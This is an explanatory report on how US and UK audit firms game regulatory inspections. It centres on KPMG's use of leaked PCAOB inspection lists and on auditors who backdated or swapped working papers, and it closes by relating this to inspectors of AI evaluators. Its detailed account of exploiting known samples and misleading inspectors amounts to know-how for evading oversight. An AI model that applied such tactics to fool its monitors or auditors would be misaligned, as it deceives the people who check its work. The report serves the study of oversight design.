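# How audit firms game inspections, and how inspectors of AI evaluators could resist it

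## How audit firms are inspected and what counts as gaming

A financial audit is an independent check on a company's accounts. US law requires listed companies to hire an outside accounting firm every year, because the managers who prepare the accounts have reasons to make them look better than they are and shareholders cannot inspect the books themselves. The auditor does not check every transaction. According to the *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, auditors examine evidence "on a test basis" and then give a written opinion on whether the financial statements are fair in all material respects, meaning free of errors big enough to matter to an investor. At larger companies, they also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, the company's own safeguards against misstatement.

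Audits are vulnerable because the company pays the auditor, and a lenient auditor is cheaper and easier to deal with. Investors see only a short report, which can look the same whether the audit was careful or careless. US audit firms long policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. That ended after the accounting scandals at Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company, both clients of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, supervises the PCAOB and appoints its board.

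How often the PCAOB inspects a firm depends on how many "issuers" (roughly, companies with publicly traded securities) the firm audits. *15 USC 7214* requires the PCAOB to inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 issuers, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. In a 2026 speech, *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a PCAOB board member said the PCAOB inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits in 2025.

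In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspects the audits of listed companies, banks and certain insurers. It visits the twelve largest firms annually and the others at least every three or six years. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 audits, 103 of them at the six largest firms. Inspectors graded 79 percent as good or needing only limited improvements, and three audits as needing significant improvements. Since April 2026, under *An evolved audit supervision approach* (2026), the FRC has been moving towards fewer graded inspections at firms with consistently good results and putting more weight on the firms' own quality systems.

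### One inspection cycle

The inspection process is slow. According to discussion slides by PCAOB staff, for a company whose financial year ended on 31 December 2024, inspectors review the audit between April and August 2025, and the PCAOB aims to publish its report on the audit firm by the end of June 2026. The reports on the largest firms actually came out on 13 August 2026, more than nineteen months after that year-end.

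The inspection team first chooses which audits to inspect, partly by risk and partly at random, and which areas of each audit to read. The firm has no say in either choice and is notified afterwards. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an enforcement order against one of the largest firms, describes how the PCAOB selects audits through confidential analysis and closely guards both the list and the method until it notifies the firm. Notice can also come in stages. In May 2015, KPMG had official notice of fewer than half of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year.

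Inspectors then read the audit file, which contains the working papers that record what the team did, found and concluded. PCAOB standards require the file to be clear enough that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit can see what work the team did, who did it and when. Inspectors also interview the team and may speak to the chair of the client's audit committee, the board committee that deals with the auditor.

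According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors have only what the auditor kept and what the company has made public. They have no direct access to the company's managers or its underlying books. Most of their evidence is therefore the audit file, which the people under inspection wrote.

If something looks wrong, the inspectors first discuss it with the firm and may read more papers. If they are still not satisfied, they send a "comment form" describing the concern, and the firm can reply in writing. Staff consider the reply and decide whether to include the matter in the draft report. The firm then has 30 days to contest the draft. A majority of the board must approve the final version, and the firm then has another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review before publication.

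The most commonly counted inspection finding is the Part I.A deficiency, which means that, in the PCAOB's view, the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it issued the audit report. It does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) lists such deficiencies in eight of 64 audits, and the inspection did not lead to a finding that the opinion was incorrect in any of the eight. Part I.B covers other breaches of PCAOB rules, such as failures to retain documents, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the rules on independence from the client. PCAOB staff have suggested replacing these labels with a severity scale that has "audit failure" at the top, but the board has not adopted it.

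Much of the inspection record is not public. The public version of the report identifies companies by letter ("Issuer A") instead of by name. Part II, which contains criticisms of the firm's system of quality control (the policies, people and checks meant to make all its audits sound), stays confidential unless the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within twelve months. Comment forms are also private, although a firm may show them to its clients' audit committees. In the UK, the FRC publishes the names of the companies whose audits it has inspected, but it sends the detailed findings in a confidential report to the audit partner and the chair of the client's audit committee.

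### Why firms care about the rate

The number of Part I.A audits divided by the number inspected gives a firm's deficiency rate. The PCAOB has repeatedly warned against treating its reports as a rating tool or comparing firms by them. People do it anyway, and it is easy to see why, since outsiders have so little else to go on. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, set the latest figures side by side for the trade press:

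| Firm | Part I.A deficiency rate, 2025 inspections |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| EY | 5% |
| PwC | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

The first four are the "Big Four", which dominate the audits of large companies. EY used its own quality report to advertise its fall from 28 percent to 5 percent, as the news site Going Concern noted in *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms This Year*.

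Audit committee chairs, who have the most say over whether an auditor keeps the job, told the PCAOB that they look at trends in deficiencies and at how their auditor compares with its peers, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. Regulators also put pressure on firms. When KPMG's deficiency rate reached 46 percent in the 2013 inspections, the SEC's chief accountant's office was highly critical, and a senior partner at the firm knew of the criticism.

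The evidence on partners' pay is weaker. PCAOB inspectors examine how a firm evaluates and pays its partners, and whether this encourages good auditing. To satisfy them, a firm could tie part of a partner's pay to inspection results, but that would also give the partner a personal reason to make those results look good. The financial penalties on record are mostly small, and they come from enforcement cases, a separate process that can follow serious violations. Thomson Reuters' *What Are the Consequences of Auditors Subject to Regulatory Enforcement Actions* describes research in which fines on individual auditors came to about 7 to 8 percent of a partner's annual income. In the UK, *Reward for failure*, by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, puts average Big Four partner pay at £872,500 in 2022 and regulatory fines between 2015 and 2022 at an average of 0.16 percent of the firms' revenue.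 On these figures, losing clients and reputation would probably hurt a firm more than a fine.

Auditors take inspection very seriously. *PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews, collected between 2012 and 2017 from auditors of various ranks and firms. The auditors described inspection as something like a criminal trial, with the inspector as prosecutor, judge and jury. They thought it had improved audits, but they also described firms managing the impression they made and piling up documents at the expense of thought.

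### Improvement, preparation, gaming and deceit

Inspection gaming is conduct that improves what an inspector sees without improving the work the inspector is meant to judge. Much of what a firm does with inspectors in mind is not gaming, and some of it is what the regulator wants.

A change counts as real improvement, not gaming, if it also improves the audits that nobody inspects. For instance, UK firms told the FRC that specialists and senior reviewers often joined an audit too late to challenge it properly. A firm that brings them in at the planning stage of every audit will probably get better inspection results because its audits are better.

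Permitted preparation helps the inspector understand the work without changing it. A team that hears of a coming inspection may reread its file and make sure that the person who tested the inventory is available to answer questions. A very literal reading of the definition of gaming would include this too, because a well-prepared team makes a better impression. Preparation differs from gaming because it should make the inspector's picture of the audit more accurate, not just more flattering.

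Coaching staff for an inspection may or may not be gaming. KPMG's training materials urged staff facing inspection to give the "best first answer", especially at the first meeting, and its national office believed that good answers significantly affected whether inspectors found deficiencies. An answer that points to a test the inspector overlooked in the file corrects a mistake, but one that steers the inspector away from a test the team never did is gaming, even if every word of it is true.

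Some gaming breaks no rule. One example is the excess paperwork described in the interviews by Westermann and colleagues. A team adds pages of checklists to the file, which makes it look thorough, but the auditors learn nothing more about the company. Another example is forecasting which audits will be inspected. In April 2015 KPMG hired an outside consultant to predict which of its audits the PCAOB would pick the following year. If a firm did this using only public facts and then moved its best people to the likely picks, those few audits would improve, but their inspection results would be a poor guide to the quality of the firm's audits as a whole.

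Deceit involves a falsehood, or information the firm has no right to hold. An auditor deceives the inspector if, after hearing of the inspection, they write up and backdate a test of a company's inventory that they never did. A firm also deceives the inspector if it obtains the secret inspection list and quietly reworks the files on it.

The boundary matters because the remedies differ. A regulator can punish deceit if it can prove it, but it cannot reasonably punish a firm for guessing correctly or keeping too many checklists. Instead, it has to design the inspection so that these bring little reward.

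### Measured quality and true quality

Suppose a firm completes 100 audits in a year and 40 of them are deficient. If an inspector draws ten at random, four of the ten will be deficient on average, so the rate the inspector measures will tend to be close to the true rate of 40 percent.

Now suppose that the firm learns which ten audits the inspector has drawn and repairs only the four that are deficient. The inspector measures a deficiency rate of zero, although 36 of the 90 audits outside the sample, or 40 percent, are still deficient. Without the repairs, a sample of ten would contain no deficient audits only about once in 230 draws, but the inspector doesn't know the firm's true rate and so has no reason to be surprised.

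Even the figure of 36 understates the number of deficient audits. A Part I.A deficiency concerns the evidence the auditor held when it issued its report, which later repairs cannot change. By the PCAOB's definition, all 40 audits remain deficient, although four no longer appear to be.

Deficiency rates are hard to interpret because the PCAOB deliberately picks many of the audits it inspects for their risk, and it does not offer the result as an estimate for the whole firm. The Big Four's combined rate fell from 26 percent in the 2023 inspections to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds of chance alone producing the last drop at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the PCAOB or the SEC may have become more lenient with the largest firms, but acknowledges that this is speculation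 and does not allege gaming. Better audits, more lenient inspectors and successful gaming would all lower the published rate, so readers can't tell from the rate alone which of them caused a drop.

The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence. AI developers increasingly use AI evaluators, which are outside organisations that test developers' systems or audit their practices. Some legislatures have begun to require such audits. The public sees little more of an evaluator's work than investors see of an auditor's. If an AI inspector checks a sample of that work, evaluators will have the same reason as audit firms to make the sampled work look better.

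## The leaked inspection lists at KPMG

KPMG obtained confidential PCAOB inspection plans each year from 2015 to 2017. The plans came from three PCAOB employees, two of whom went to work for the firm. The case is unusually well documented because KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's 2019 order and several of the people involved testified at a criminal trial. But the order's findings do not bind the individuals, and two of them, David Middendorf of KPMG and Jeffrey Wada of the PCAOB, fought the charges against them.

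### Why KPMG wanted the lists

Inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they reviewed in the 2013 inspections, or 46 percent, up from 34 percent the year before. *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the 2014 failure rate at 54 percent. KPMG received about twice as many inspection comments that year as its competitors, according to the Justice Department's *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader and KPMG Executive Director Pleads Guilty*. In December 2014, the PCAOB's board rebuked the firm's leaders at a meeting that Thomas Whittle, a senior partner, later remembered as "sort of a punch in the gut".

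Some of KPMG's response was what a regulator would want. Its national office, which was responsible for the firm's system of quality control, set up monitoring programmes in which specialists worked with audit teams and reviewed their working papers. One programme covered the allowance for loan and lease losses, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects borrowers not to repay. The allowance is an estimate, so the auditor has to test the bank's assumptions and judgement. PCAOB inspectors had repeatedly found KPMG's testing weak. KPMG had presented the programme as proof that it took audit quality seriously, so another bad year for its bank audits would have been embarrassing.

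The firm also recruited from the PCAOB. It hired Brian Sweet, an associate director who had worked on the team that inspected KPMG, as a partner on $525,000 a year, up from about $240,000. Whittle, his new boss, testified that he told Sweet he was most valuable on arrival, because his knowledge of the regulator would go out of date. A firm can have good reasons to hire a former inspector, but the offer and Whittle's remark gave Sweet a strong reason to share what he knew quickly and to keep in touch with people who knew more.

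### 2015: the full list, mostly too late

Shortly before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files from an internal database and took them with him on a personal hard drive, along with paper documents. The material included the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the focus areas (the parts of each audit that inspectors meant to examine) and all the criteria the PCAOB used to choose audits. He also had inspection manuals and drafts of comment forms.

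Sweet started at KPMG on 4 May. Over lunch that day, partners asked him whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular client, and he indicated that it would. Sweet testified that the next day Middendorf, who oversaw audit quality in the national office, told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf told the court that he had asked Sweet to share only what Sweet was allowed to share. Within days, Whittle asked for the inspection list, and Sweet sent him all of it. Whittle forwarded it to Middendorf with the note "Obviously, very sensitive. We will not be broadcasting this."

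By then KPMG had locked the files of all but two of the audits on the list. The SEC found no sign that the leak led anyone to change working papers that year. But Whittle had Sweet tell some of the partners in charge of listed audits why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so that they could prepare better answers for the inspectors. Sweet also passed the selection criteria to the consultant KPMG had hired to predict the next year's inspections.

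In April 2016, Sweet also sent confidential PCAOB comment forms to a KPMG partner who was trying to win the audit of a Spanish bank. The forms described how another firm had fallen short in auditing a different Spanish bank.

Sweet also began getting information from Cynthia Holder, a friend who was still an inspections leader at the PCAOB and wanted to join him at KPMG. On 12 May he asked her for a confidential document about KPMG's audits, and she sent it the same day. The SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2019) adds that they used personal email accounts, and that about two weeks later Holder told the PCAOB's ethics group that she was withdrawing from all work on KPMG because she hoped to work there. Her recusal did not stop her from passing on news about KPMG's inspections. On 17 June she told Sweet that the PCAOB had cancelled a planned inspection of the firm and would not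 replace it. She joined KPMG in August.

Sweet's testimony, as POGO reports it, suggests that inspectors' job-hunting may have affected the inspections themselves. While Holder was still a PCAOB inspector, she called Sweet to ask whether she should cite a possible problem in a KPMG audit, and agreed when he advised against it. Another inspector sent Sweet a résumé and then, he said, went easy on KPMG in an inspection. Both accounts rest on the word of Sweet, who was cooperating with prosecutors, but the harm they describe would not show up in a leaked document.

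### 2016: thirteen names and seven banks

Wada, another inspections leader at the PCAOB and a friend of Holder's, learned in early March 2016 that he had not won a promotion. He told a colleague that the PCAOB had "screwed" him. On 28 March he rang Holder, who advised KPMG's bank audit teams, and read out the names of 13 clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Eleven were banks or other financial companies, and Wada seems to have thought the other two were as well.

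Wada had once worked on KPMG inspections, but by 2016 the PCAOB had assigned him to a different firm. Sweet testified that, according to Holder, Wada had opened the KPMG team's schedule in the PCAOB's inspections database. If so, the system let an inspector read the plans for a firm he was not assigned to inspect.

The names reached Middendorf, Whittle and David Britt, a partner who co-led KPMG's banking group, on the same day. SEC staff had told KPMG's leaders in February that they had significant concerns about the firm's audits, and Middendorf now told the others to use the list to protect the firm from more criticism. This time the audit teams could still edit their working papers. KPMG had already issued its audit reports on these clients, but the teams were within the 45 days that the rules allowed for assembling their final files.

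Seven of the 13 clients were banks in the loan-loss monitoring programme, which covered 35 audits. The national office wanted to go through those seven audits before the PCAOB inspected them, and the programme gave the partners a cover story. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of David Britt, CPA* (2021), Britt emailed the partners in charge of all 35 audits, asking for more information as part of the programme's "wrap up". Middendorf and Whittle told those who knew about the list to keep quiet about it. Britt also asked a subordinate to carry out a "stealth" review of another client's file.

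Over the next few weeks, Sweet, Holder and others in the national office reread the seven files and proposed changes. The audit teams decided which changes to make. Some of the people who edited the files may therefore have believed they were taking part in an ordinary quality review.

The inspection results improved sharply. Inspectors made no comments about the general loan-loss allowance, an area where KPMG had a history of criticism. They named two of the reviewed bank audits "positive quality events", meaning audits so good that the PCAOB wanted to learn why they had succeeded. In a presentation prepared for the PCAOB, KPMG credited its own quality controls. But Whittle worried that without a list for the next year, the deficiencies would return and the firm would struggle to explain why.

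After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found loan-loss deficiencies in six. That result counts against KPMG's explanation, although the monitoring programme was real and might have improved the audits.

Sweet testified that the secret review of one audit found very significant deficiencies, and that KPMG changed the audit's conclusion as a result. The correction probably left the company's investors better off. But according to Sweet, KPMG also deterred the PCAOB from inspecting the audit by reporting the problem first, so the regulator lost a chance to record a serious failure in KPMG's original work.

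### 2017: forty-seven names before the audits were finished

In early January 2017, Wada gave Holder a preliminary inspection list for the coming year. Sweet warned the partners in charge of two of the listed audits. Middendorf and Whittle then assigned extra national office staff to two audits still under way. Middendorf was the quality reviewer on one of them, responsible for checking the team's most important judgements before it issued its report.

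On 10 January Wada sent Holder his résumé, writing that he was "trying to sell myself to KPMG". In early February he texted her that he had "the grocery list", and then gave her 47 stock tickers, which she understood to be the final list of KPMG audits for inspection. He also passed on the focus areas for the banks and a PCAOB list of KPMG partners with "poor performance evaluations". When Sweet asked what they should do with it all, Middendorf replied that it was "too good not to use".

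In 2017 the list arrived while the audits were still in progress, not after they were over as in previous years, so the teams had time to do more testing as well as tidy up the record of what they had done. Whittle told Sweet to warn certain partners and to be careful how he put it, but one of the partners Sweet spoke to suspected that the firm had obtained confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, and the firm told the PCAOB and began an investigation before anyone could change the relevant working papers.

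Sweet and Holder agreed to tell KPMG's lawyers, falsely, that the ticker symbols had come by post with no return address. Holder also deleted some of her texts with Wada before handing over her phone.

The scheme lasted almost two years while only a few people knew about it. But to benefit much from the 2017 list, the national office had to involve the people running the audits, any of whom might object.

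### What each kind of information was worth

KPMG knew which clients would be inspected, so it could concentrate its effort on them. It could closely review seven bank files in a few weeks, but reviewing all 35 in the programme as closely would have taken about five times the work.

A team that also knows which areas inspectors will focus on, such as the loan-loss allowance, can spend its time on those and leave the rest of the file alone.

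A partner who knew the criteria the PCAOB had used to select an audit could guess what worried the inspectors and prepare for their questions. The criteria also help a firm predict future selections, and unlike a list of inspections, they stay useful until the regulator changes its method.

What the firm could do with the leaked information depended on when it received it. During an audit, a firm can still do the missing work, so an early leak might produce a few better audits. After issuing the report but before locking the file, it can alter the working papers but not the evidence it held when it signed. Once the file is locked, it can only coach the team for the inspection.

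The first two years suggest that when KPMG got the leaked information mattered more than how complete it was. In 2015 KPMG had the full list, the focus areas and the criteria, but apparently changed no files. In 2016 it had only 13 names, yet its inspection results on loan losses improved dramatically.

### Penalties for the firm and its people

In January 2018, the SEC and the Justice Department brought parallel cases against the six people involved. In the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), an enforcement official called their conduct "literally stealing the exam".

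KPMG settled with the SEC for $50 million in June 2019. The penalty covered both the leaked lists and widespread cheating on the firm's training exams, and the order does not divide the sum between them. The SEC gave KPMG credit for reporting the misconduct and for cooperating.

The settlement required KPMG to review its controls on ethics and integrity and hire an independent consultant to check the review. KPMG could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations, but if the two could not agree, the consultant's decision was final. KPMG could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval, and the consultant could not take other work from KPMG during the job or for two years afterwards. The ban on other work seems well chosen, given that the scandal began with people hoping for jobs at the firm they were meant to check. All audit staff had to take at least 12 hours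 of ethics training a year, and the chief executive had to certify compliance.

Other regulators added smaller penalties. According to Compliance Week's *All Jeffrey Wada articles*, the PCAOB fined Scott Marcello, KPMG's former head of audit, a then-record $100,000 for supervisory failures, and California fined the firm $1.3 million.

The SEC barred four of the six individuals from practising before it as accountants, which in effect keeps them out of the audits of listed companies. It suspended the other two, Middendorf and Wada, in January 2020 because of their criminal convictions, as the SEC's *In the Matter of David Middendorf, CPA* (2020) records in Middendorf's case. Its own proceedings against them ended in June 2023 for an unrelated reason. The SEC acts as both prosecutor and judge in such proceedings and is supposed to keep the two roles apart. Cosgrove (2023) explains that the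 SEC had failed to block its enforcement staff from certain databases, and administrative staff on the prosecuting side had opened memos written for the judging side. The SEC's *In re Pending Administrative Proceedings* (2023) reports no evidence that this harmed anyone, but dismissed the affected cases, including those against Middendorf and Wada, without ruling on their merits.

| Person | Position | Criminal case | SEC case |
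|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Sweet | PCAOB, then KPMG | Pleaded guilty; judge vacated conviction, February 2024 | Barred, January 2018 |
| Cynthia Holder | PCAOB, then KPMG | Pleaded guilty and served eight months; judge vacated conviction, March 2024 | Barred, November 2019 |
| Jeffrey Wada | PCAOB | Convicted at trial, 2019; prosecutors later dropped the case | Dismissed, June 2023 |
| David Middendorf | KPMG | Convicted at trial, 2019; prosecutors later dropped the case | Dismissed, June 2023 |
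| Thomas Whittle | KPMG | Pleaded guilty; judge vacated conviction, February 2024 | Barred, July 2021 |
| David Britt | KPMG | Pleaded guilty; judge vacated conviction, January 2024 | Barred, July 2021 |

### How the criminal case collapsed

Prosecutors had charged Middendorf and Wada with conspiracy to defraud the SEC and with wire fraud, which is a scheme to obtain money or property by deceit using electronic communications. Before the trial, the defendants argued that an inspection list was not property. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the lists were "something of value" because the PCAOB had spent time and resources making them.

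In March 2019, after a four-week trial, the jury acquitted both men of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them on every wire fraud count they faced. Their convictions therefore depended entirely on the lists counting as property. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both remained free while they appealed.

*United States v. Blaszczak* concerned a different leak, of a federal health agency's confidential plans for new rules. The federal appeals court in New York at first accepted that such plans could be property. In 2020 the Supreme Court took a narrower view of property fraud in *Kelly v. United States*, and it then told the appeals court to reconsider *Blaszczak*. In December 2022 the appeals court held that the plans were not property under the wire fraud statute.

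The distinction is between what a government body owns and what it does as a regulator. Someone who tricks an agency out of money takes its property. A plan for a future regulation matters because it shows how the agency means to use its power, and someone who learns of it early has not taken any of the agency's property.

In July 2023, prosecutors conceded that the same reasoning covered the inspection lists. In a motion filed under the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's standard form, *Motion Information Statement*, they accepted that the lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power. The PCAOB had spent staff time on the lists, but depriving it of that time was not an object of the scheme, so the labour cost could not sustain the convictions. According to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023), the appeals court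 granted the motion on 5 December 2023, which allowed the government to drop the case.

Those who had pleaded guilty had their convictions thrown out soon afterwards. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-KPMG Partner Gets Wire Fraud Conspiracy Conviction Expunged* (2024) quotes the district court as saying that Britt's conviction had "a fatal constitutional taint", because the prosecution had offered no proof of one element of the crime. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Ex-KPMG Partners’ Convictions Tossed in Cheating Plot* (2024) reported that Whittle and Sweet obtained the same relief in February 2024. Holder obtained it in March.

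None of this was a finding that the leak had not happened or was acceptable. KPMG's admissions, its penalty and the four bars did not depend on the wire fraud statute.

### What remains against a future leaker

Prosecutors can still charge conspiracy to defraud the United States, a crime that does not have to involve property. Holder had pleaded guilty to this charge as well. According to Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024), the judge said *Blaszczak* did not affect the charge. He vacated her conviction on it anyway because it seemed unfair to leave her worse off than co-defendants who had gone to trial and been acquitted of it. The only jury to consider the charge in this case rejected it despite emails, texts and insiders' testimony, so a prosecutor would have to think hard before relying on this charge alone.

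The SEC's disciplinary powers are more dependable because they don't require proof that a list is property. The PCAOB's *Ethics Code* forbids staff to disclose non-public information they learned through their work, even after they leave. The SEC used the code against Sweet and Holder. It can also use the code against people who never worked for the PCAOB: the SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021) finds that Whittle aided and abetted Sweet's breaches. A separate PCAOB rule requires auditors to act with integrity, and it covers the firm as well as its partners.

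A bar can end an audit partner's career, but it means much less to an inspector who is leaving the profession or close to retirement. Legislators could close this gap by making it a crime to disclose or knowingly use a confidential inspection plan, whether or not the plan counts as property. A law that sets up a new inspectorate, such as one for AI evaluators, could include this offence from the start.

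### Controls on the inspector's own staff

The PCAOB already had rules on secrecy when the leaks began. Its staff had to certify every year that they complied with the ethics code. The code also required professional staff to disclose any job negotiations with an audit firm and to withdraw from matters directly affecting that firm. After leaving, they could not represent anyone before the PCAOB for a year.

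These rules had gaps. The code defines negotiation as interviewing, or discussing or accepting an offer, so an inspector can pursue a job for some time before having to disclose it. The one-year restriction bars a former inspector from dealing with the PCAOB on a firm's behalf, but does not stop them from joining the firm the day after they leave and advising it internally, which is how Sweet was most useful to KPMG.

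The PCAOB has published little about what it changed. In its January 2018 *Statement on DOJ Charges and SEC Enforcement Actions*, the PCAOB said it had "reviewed and reinforced" its safeguards as soon as it learned of the leak, and that its new board would keep reviewing its technology, security and ethics controls. Clayton (2018), then chairman of the SEC, wrote in *Statement on Charges Against Former KPMG and PCAOB Personnel* that the PCAOB's remedial action had included information technology and security. Neither statement explains who can now open an inspection list, or whether anyone checks the access records.

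*PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak* (Haggerty, 2018) reported the only specific change on record, which barred senior PCAOB staff for one year from seeking jobs with the firms they inspect. The previous chairman introduced the ban in the summer of 2017, and his successor was reviewing it by January 2018. The PCAOB's published ethics code, which shows no amendments after 2014, doesn't include the ban. The PCAOB may have kept it as an internal policy or dropped it.

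Such a ban would probably have delayed Sweet's move to KPMG until his list was out of date. It might not have applied to Wada, who was inspecting another firm when he leaked, although without Holder at KPMG he would have had no obvious person to call. Limiting each firm's list to the team inspecting that firm would have been a better control for Wada. It would not have stopped Sweet, who had worked on KPMG inspections and had a reason to see the plans. To guard against someone like him, the regulator needs to block or detect bulk copying, cut off access when an inspector starts looking for another job, and redraw the unannounced part of the list when that inspector leaves. The PCAOB had announced fewer than half of the inspections on the 2015 list when Whittle obtained it, so a new draw could have made much of Sweet's list useless.

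A longer or wider ban on changing jobs could make it harder to recruit good inspectors. Most people who can judge a complex audit learned to do so at an audit firm, and fewer of them might become inspectors if they could not return to the firms. POGO searched LinkedIn profiles in November 2019 and found more than 340 PCAOB employees who had worked for the Big Four, out of a budgeted staff of 838. It also found more than 160 people who had moved from the PCAOB to the Big Four. Among current employees who had moved directly between the two, half showed a gap of two months or less.

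Hiring inspectors may also help audits. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires by improving audit quality* describes research in which firms with unusually many deficiencies (about 16 in an inspection, compared with about 9) hired roughly one extra person with PCAOB experience over the next 18 months. The new hire might teach the firm to do better audits or might bring confidential information from the PCAOB. Either could improve the firm's inspection results, so it is hard to judge from those results whether hiring from the regulator is harmful.

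George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) argues for still letting people move between regulators and audit firms, but with stronger safeguards. It suggests the SEC's fellowship for experienced accountants as a model, since fellows serve for a fixed period. The regulator would then at least know in advance when someone was leaving. But a fellow who returned to an audit firm would bring recent inside knowledge, so the arrangement would be safe only if the regulator had kept that firm's inspection plans from the fellow.

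Rules for staff also don't cover the people at the top. Testimony at the trial revealed that senior KPMG partners had met privately with one or two members of the PCAOB's five-member board, at places such as a hotel near the PCAOB's Washington headquarters. According to POGO, these meetings gave KPMG's leaders a preview of the questions they would face at formal meetings with the full board. Prosecutors did not treat the private meetings as part of the crime, and restrictions on the inspection database would not have prevented them.

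## Altering audit files before inspectors see them

Even without a leaked list, an audit team can improve a file before inspectors read it, because the regulator tells the firm which audits it has chosen. If the team rereads its papers and finds a gap, the rules let it explain the gap and sometimes fill it openly. Filling it in secret can end a career, but auditors at both the largest and the smallest firms have done it.

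### The life of an audit file

During an audit, the team tests the client's accounts and records each test in a working paper. The person who did the work signs the paper off, then a more senior colleague reviews and signs it. The team can rewrite papers freely at this stage, because correcting them is part of the job. It must finish all necessary testing and review before the firm issues its report.

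The team then has 14 days, cut from 45 by the PCAOB, to assemble the file. It is not supposed to carry on with the audit during this time. The period ends on the documentation completion date, when the firm locks the file. After that, nobody may remove a paper. An auditor may still add one, but it has to show who prepared it, when it was added and why.

Some late additions are routine. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) gives the example of audit hours. A US firm usually has 35 days to file a form about who took part in an audit, and the audit file must include the firm's calculation of the total hours. If the final hours come in after the file is locked, the firm adds them then.

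Late signatures often cause problems. Suppose a reviewer reads a paper on 10 February but forgets to sign it until 3 March. CPA Ontario's *Settlement Agreement* with the audit firm Deloitte explains that, under Canadian standards, the reviewer should date the signature 3 March and add a note that the review took place on 10 February. Dating the signature 10 February is backdating, even though the review happened that day.

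| Stage | What the team may do | What would deceive an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Audit under way | Do tests, correct papers, answer reviewers' questions | Write up a test or sign for a review that nobody did |
| Report issued, file open | Sort the papers and finish the record of work already done | Do a missing test and date it before the report |
| File locked | Add a paper that gives its author, date and reason | Delete, replace or backdate a paper |
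| Inspection under way | Explain the file, or offer a new paper as new | Offer a new paper as an old one |

An audit team gains little by doing a missing test late and labeling it as late, because the inspector can still record a Part I.A deficiency. The team can hide the deficiency only by backdating the test.

### Editing papers already in the file

Humayoun Khan was a PwC audit manager working on the audit of a company whose financial year ended in October 2015. Going Concern's *PCAOB Doesn’t Take Kindly to Auditors Who Alter Audit Documentation* quotes the PCAOB's order against him. Shortly after the team archived its file, Khan learned that the PCAOB would inspect the audit. He reread a memo describing how the team had evaluated the company's disclosures about liquidity risk, the danger of running short of cash.

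PwC kept its electronic papers in a read-only archive, but this memo was in a paper binder at the firm's records centre, and a junior colleague still had an electronic copy on his computer. Khan asked the colleague to change the copy, then made further changes himself. By 14 March 2016 they had substantially rewritten the description of the team's work. The team had checked out the binder, and Khan had the new version put in place of the old one. He gave the inspectors the new version without mentioning the changes. The PCAOB barred him for one year.

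PwC had properly locked the electronic part of the file, but this memo was in a binder, and anyone who could check out the binder could replace a page.

Hay & Watson, a firm in Vancouver, never assembled a final file for a 2019 audit. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions Canadian firm over noncooperation with inspections*, the firm's owner, Essop Mia, and his colleagues altered, added to and backdated papers months after the deadline and shortly before a PCAOB inspection. They then handed the papers over without disclosing the changes. The PCAOB permanently revoked the firm's registration and permanently barred Mia. Compliance Week's *Hay & Watson loses PCAOB registration over altered audit docs* reported that the two also had to pay a joint fine of $50,000.

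Heber Maughan was the partner in charge of every issuer audit at his firm, MaughanSullivan. According to *PCAOB Punishes Audit Partner for Altering Workpapers, Thwarting Processes* (Bramwell, 2025), during inspections in 2020 and 2023 he gave inspectors papers for five audits that he had created or changed several months after the deadline. Some carried sign-off dates suggesting that he had prepared them during the original audits.

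When the PCAOB's enforcement staff began to investigate, Maughan gave them the same five sets, along with altered papers for three more audits. He had made some of those changes more than two years late. In February 2025 the PCAOB barred him permanently and fined him $10,000. It would have fined him $75,000 if he could have afforded it. He neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Passing off new papers as old

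A team can also leave the locked file alone, write a new paper and tell the inspectors it is an old one. Auditors at KPMG's UK firm, a separate partnership from the US firm that obtained the inspection lists, did this in two FRC inspections. The first, in 2015, covered the 2014 audit of Regenersis, a technology services company. The second, in 2017, covered the 2016 audit of Carillion, a construction and services group that collapsed in January 2018.

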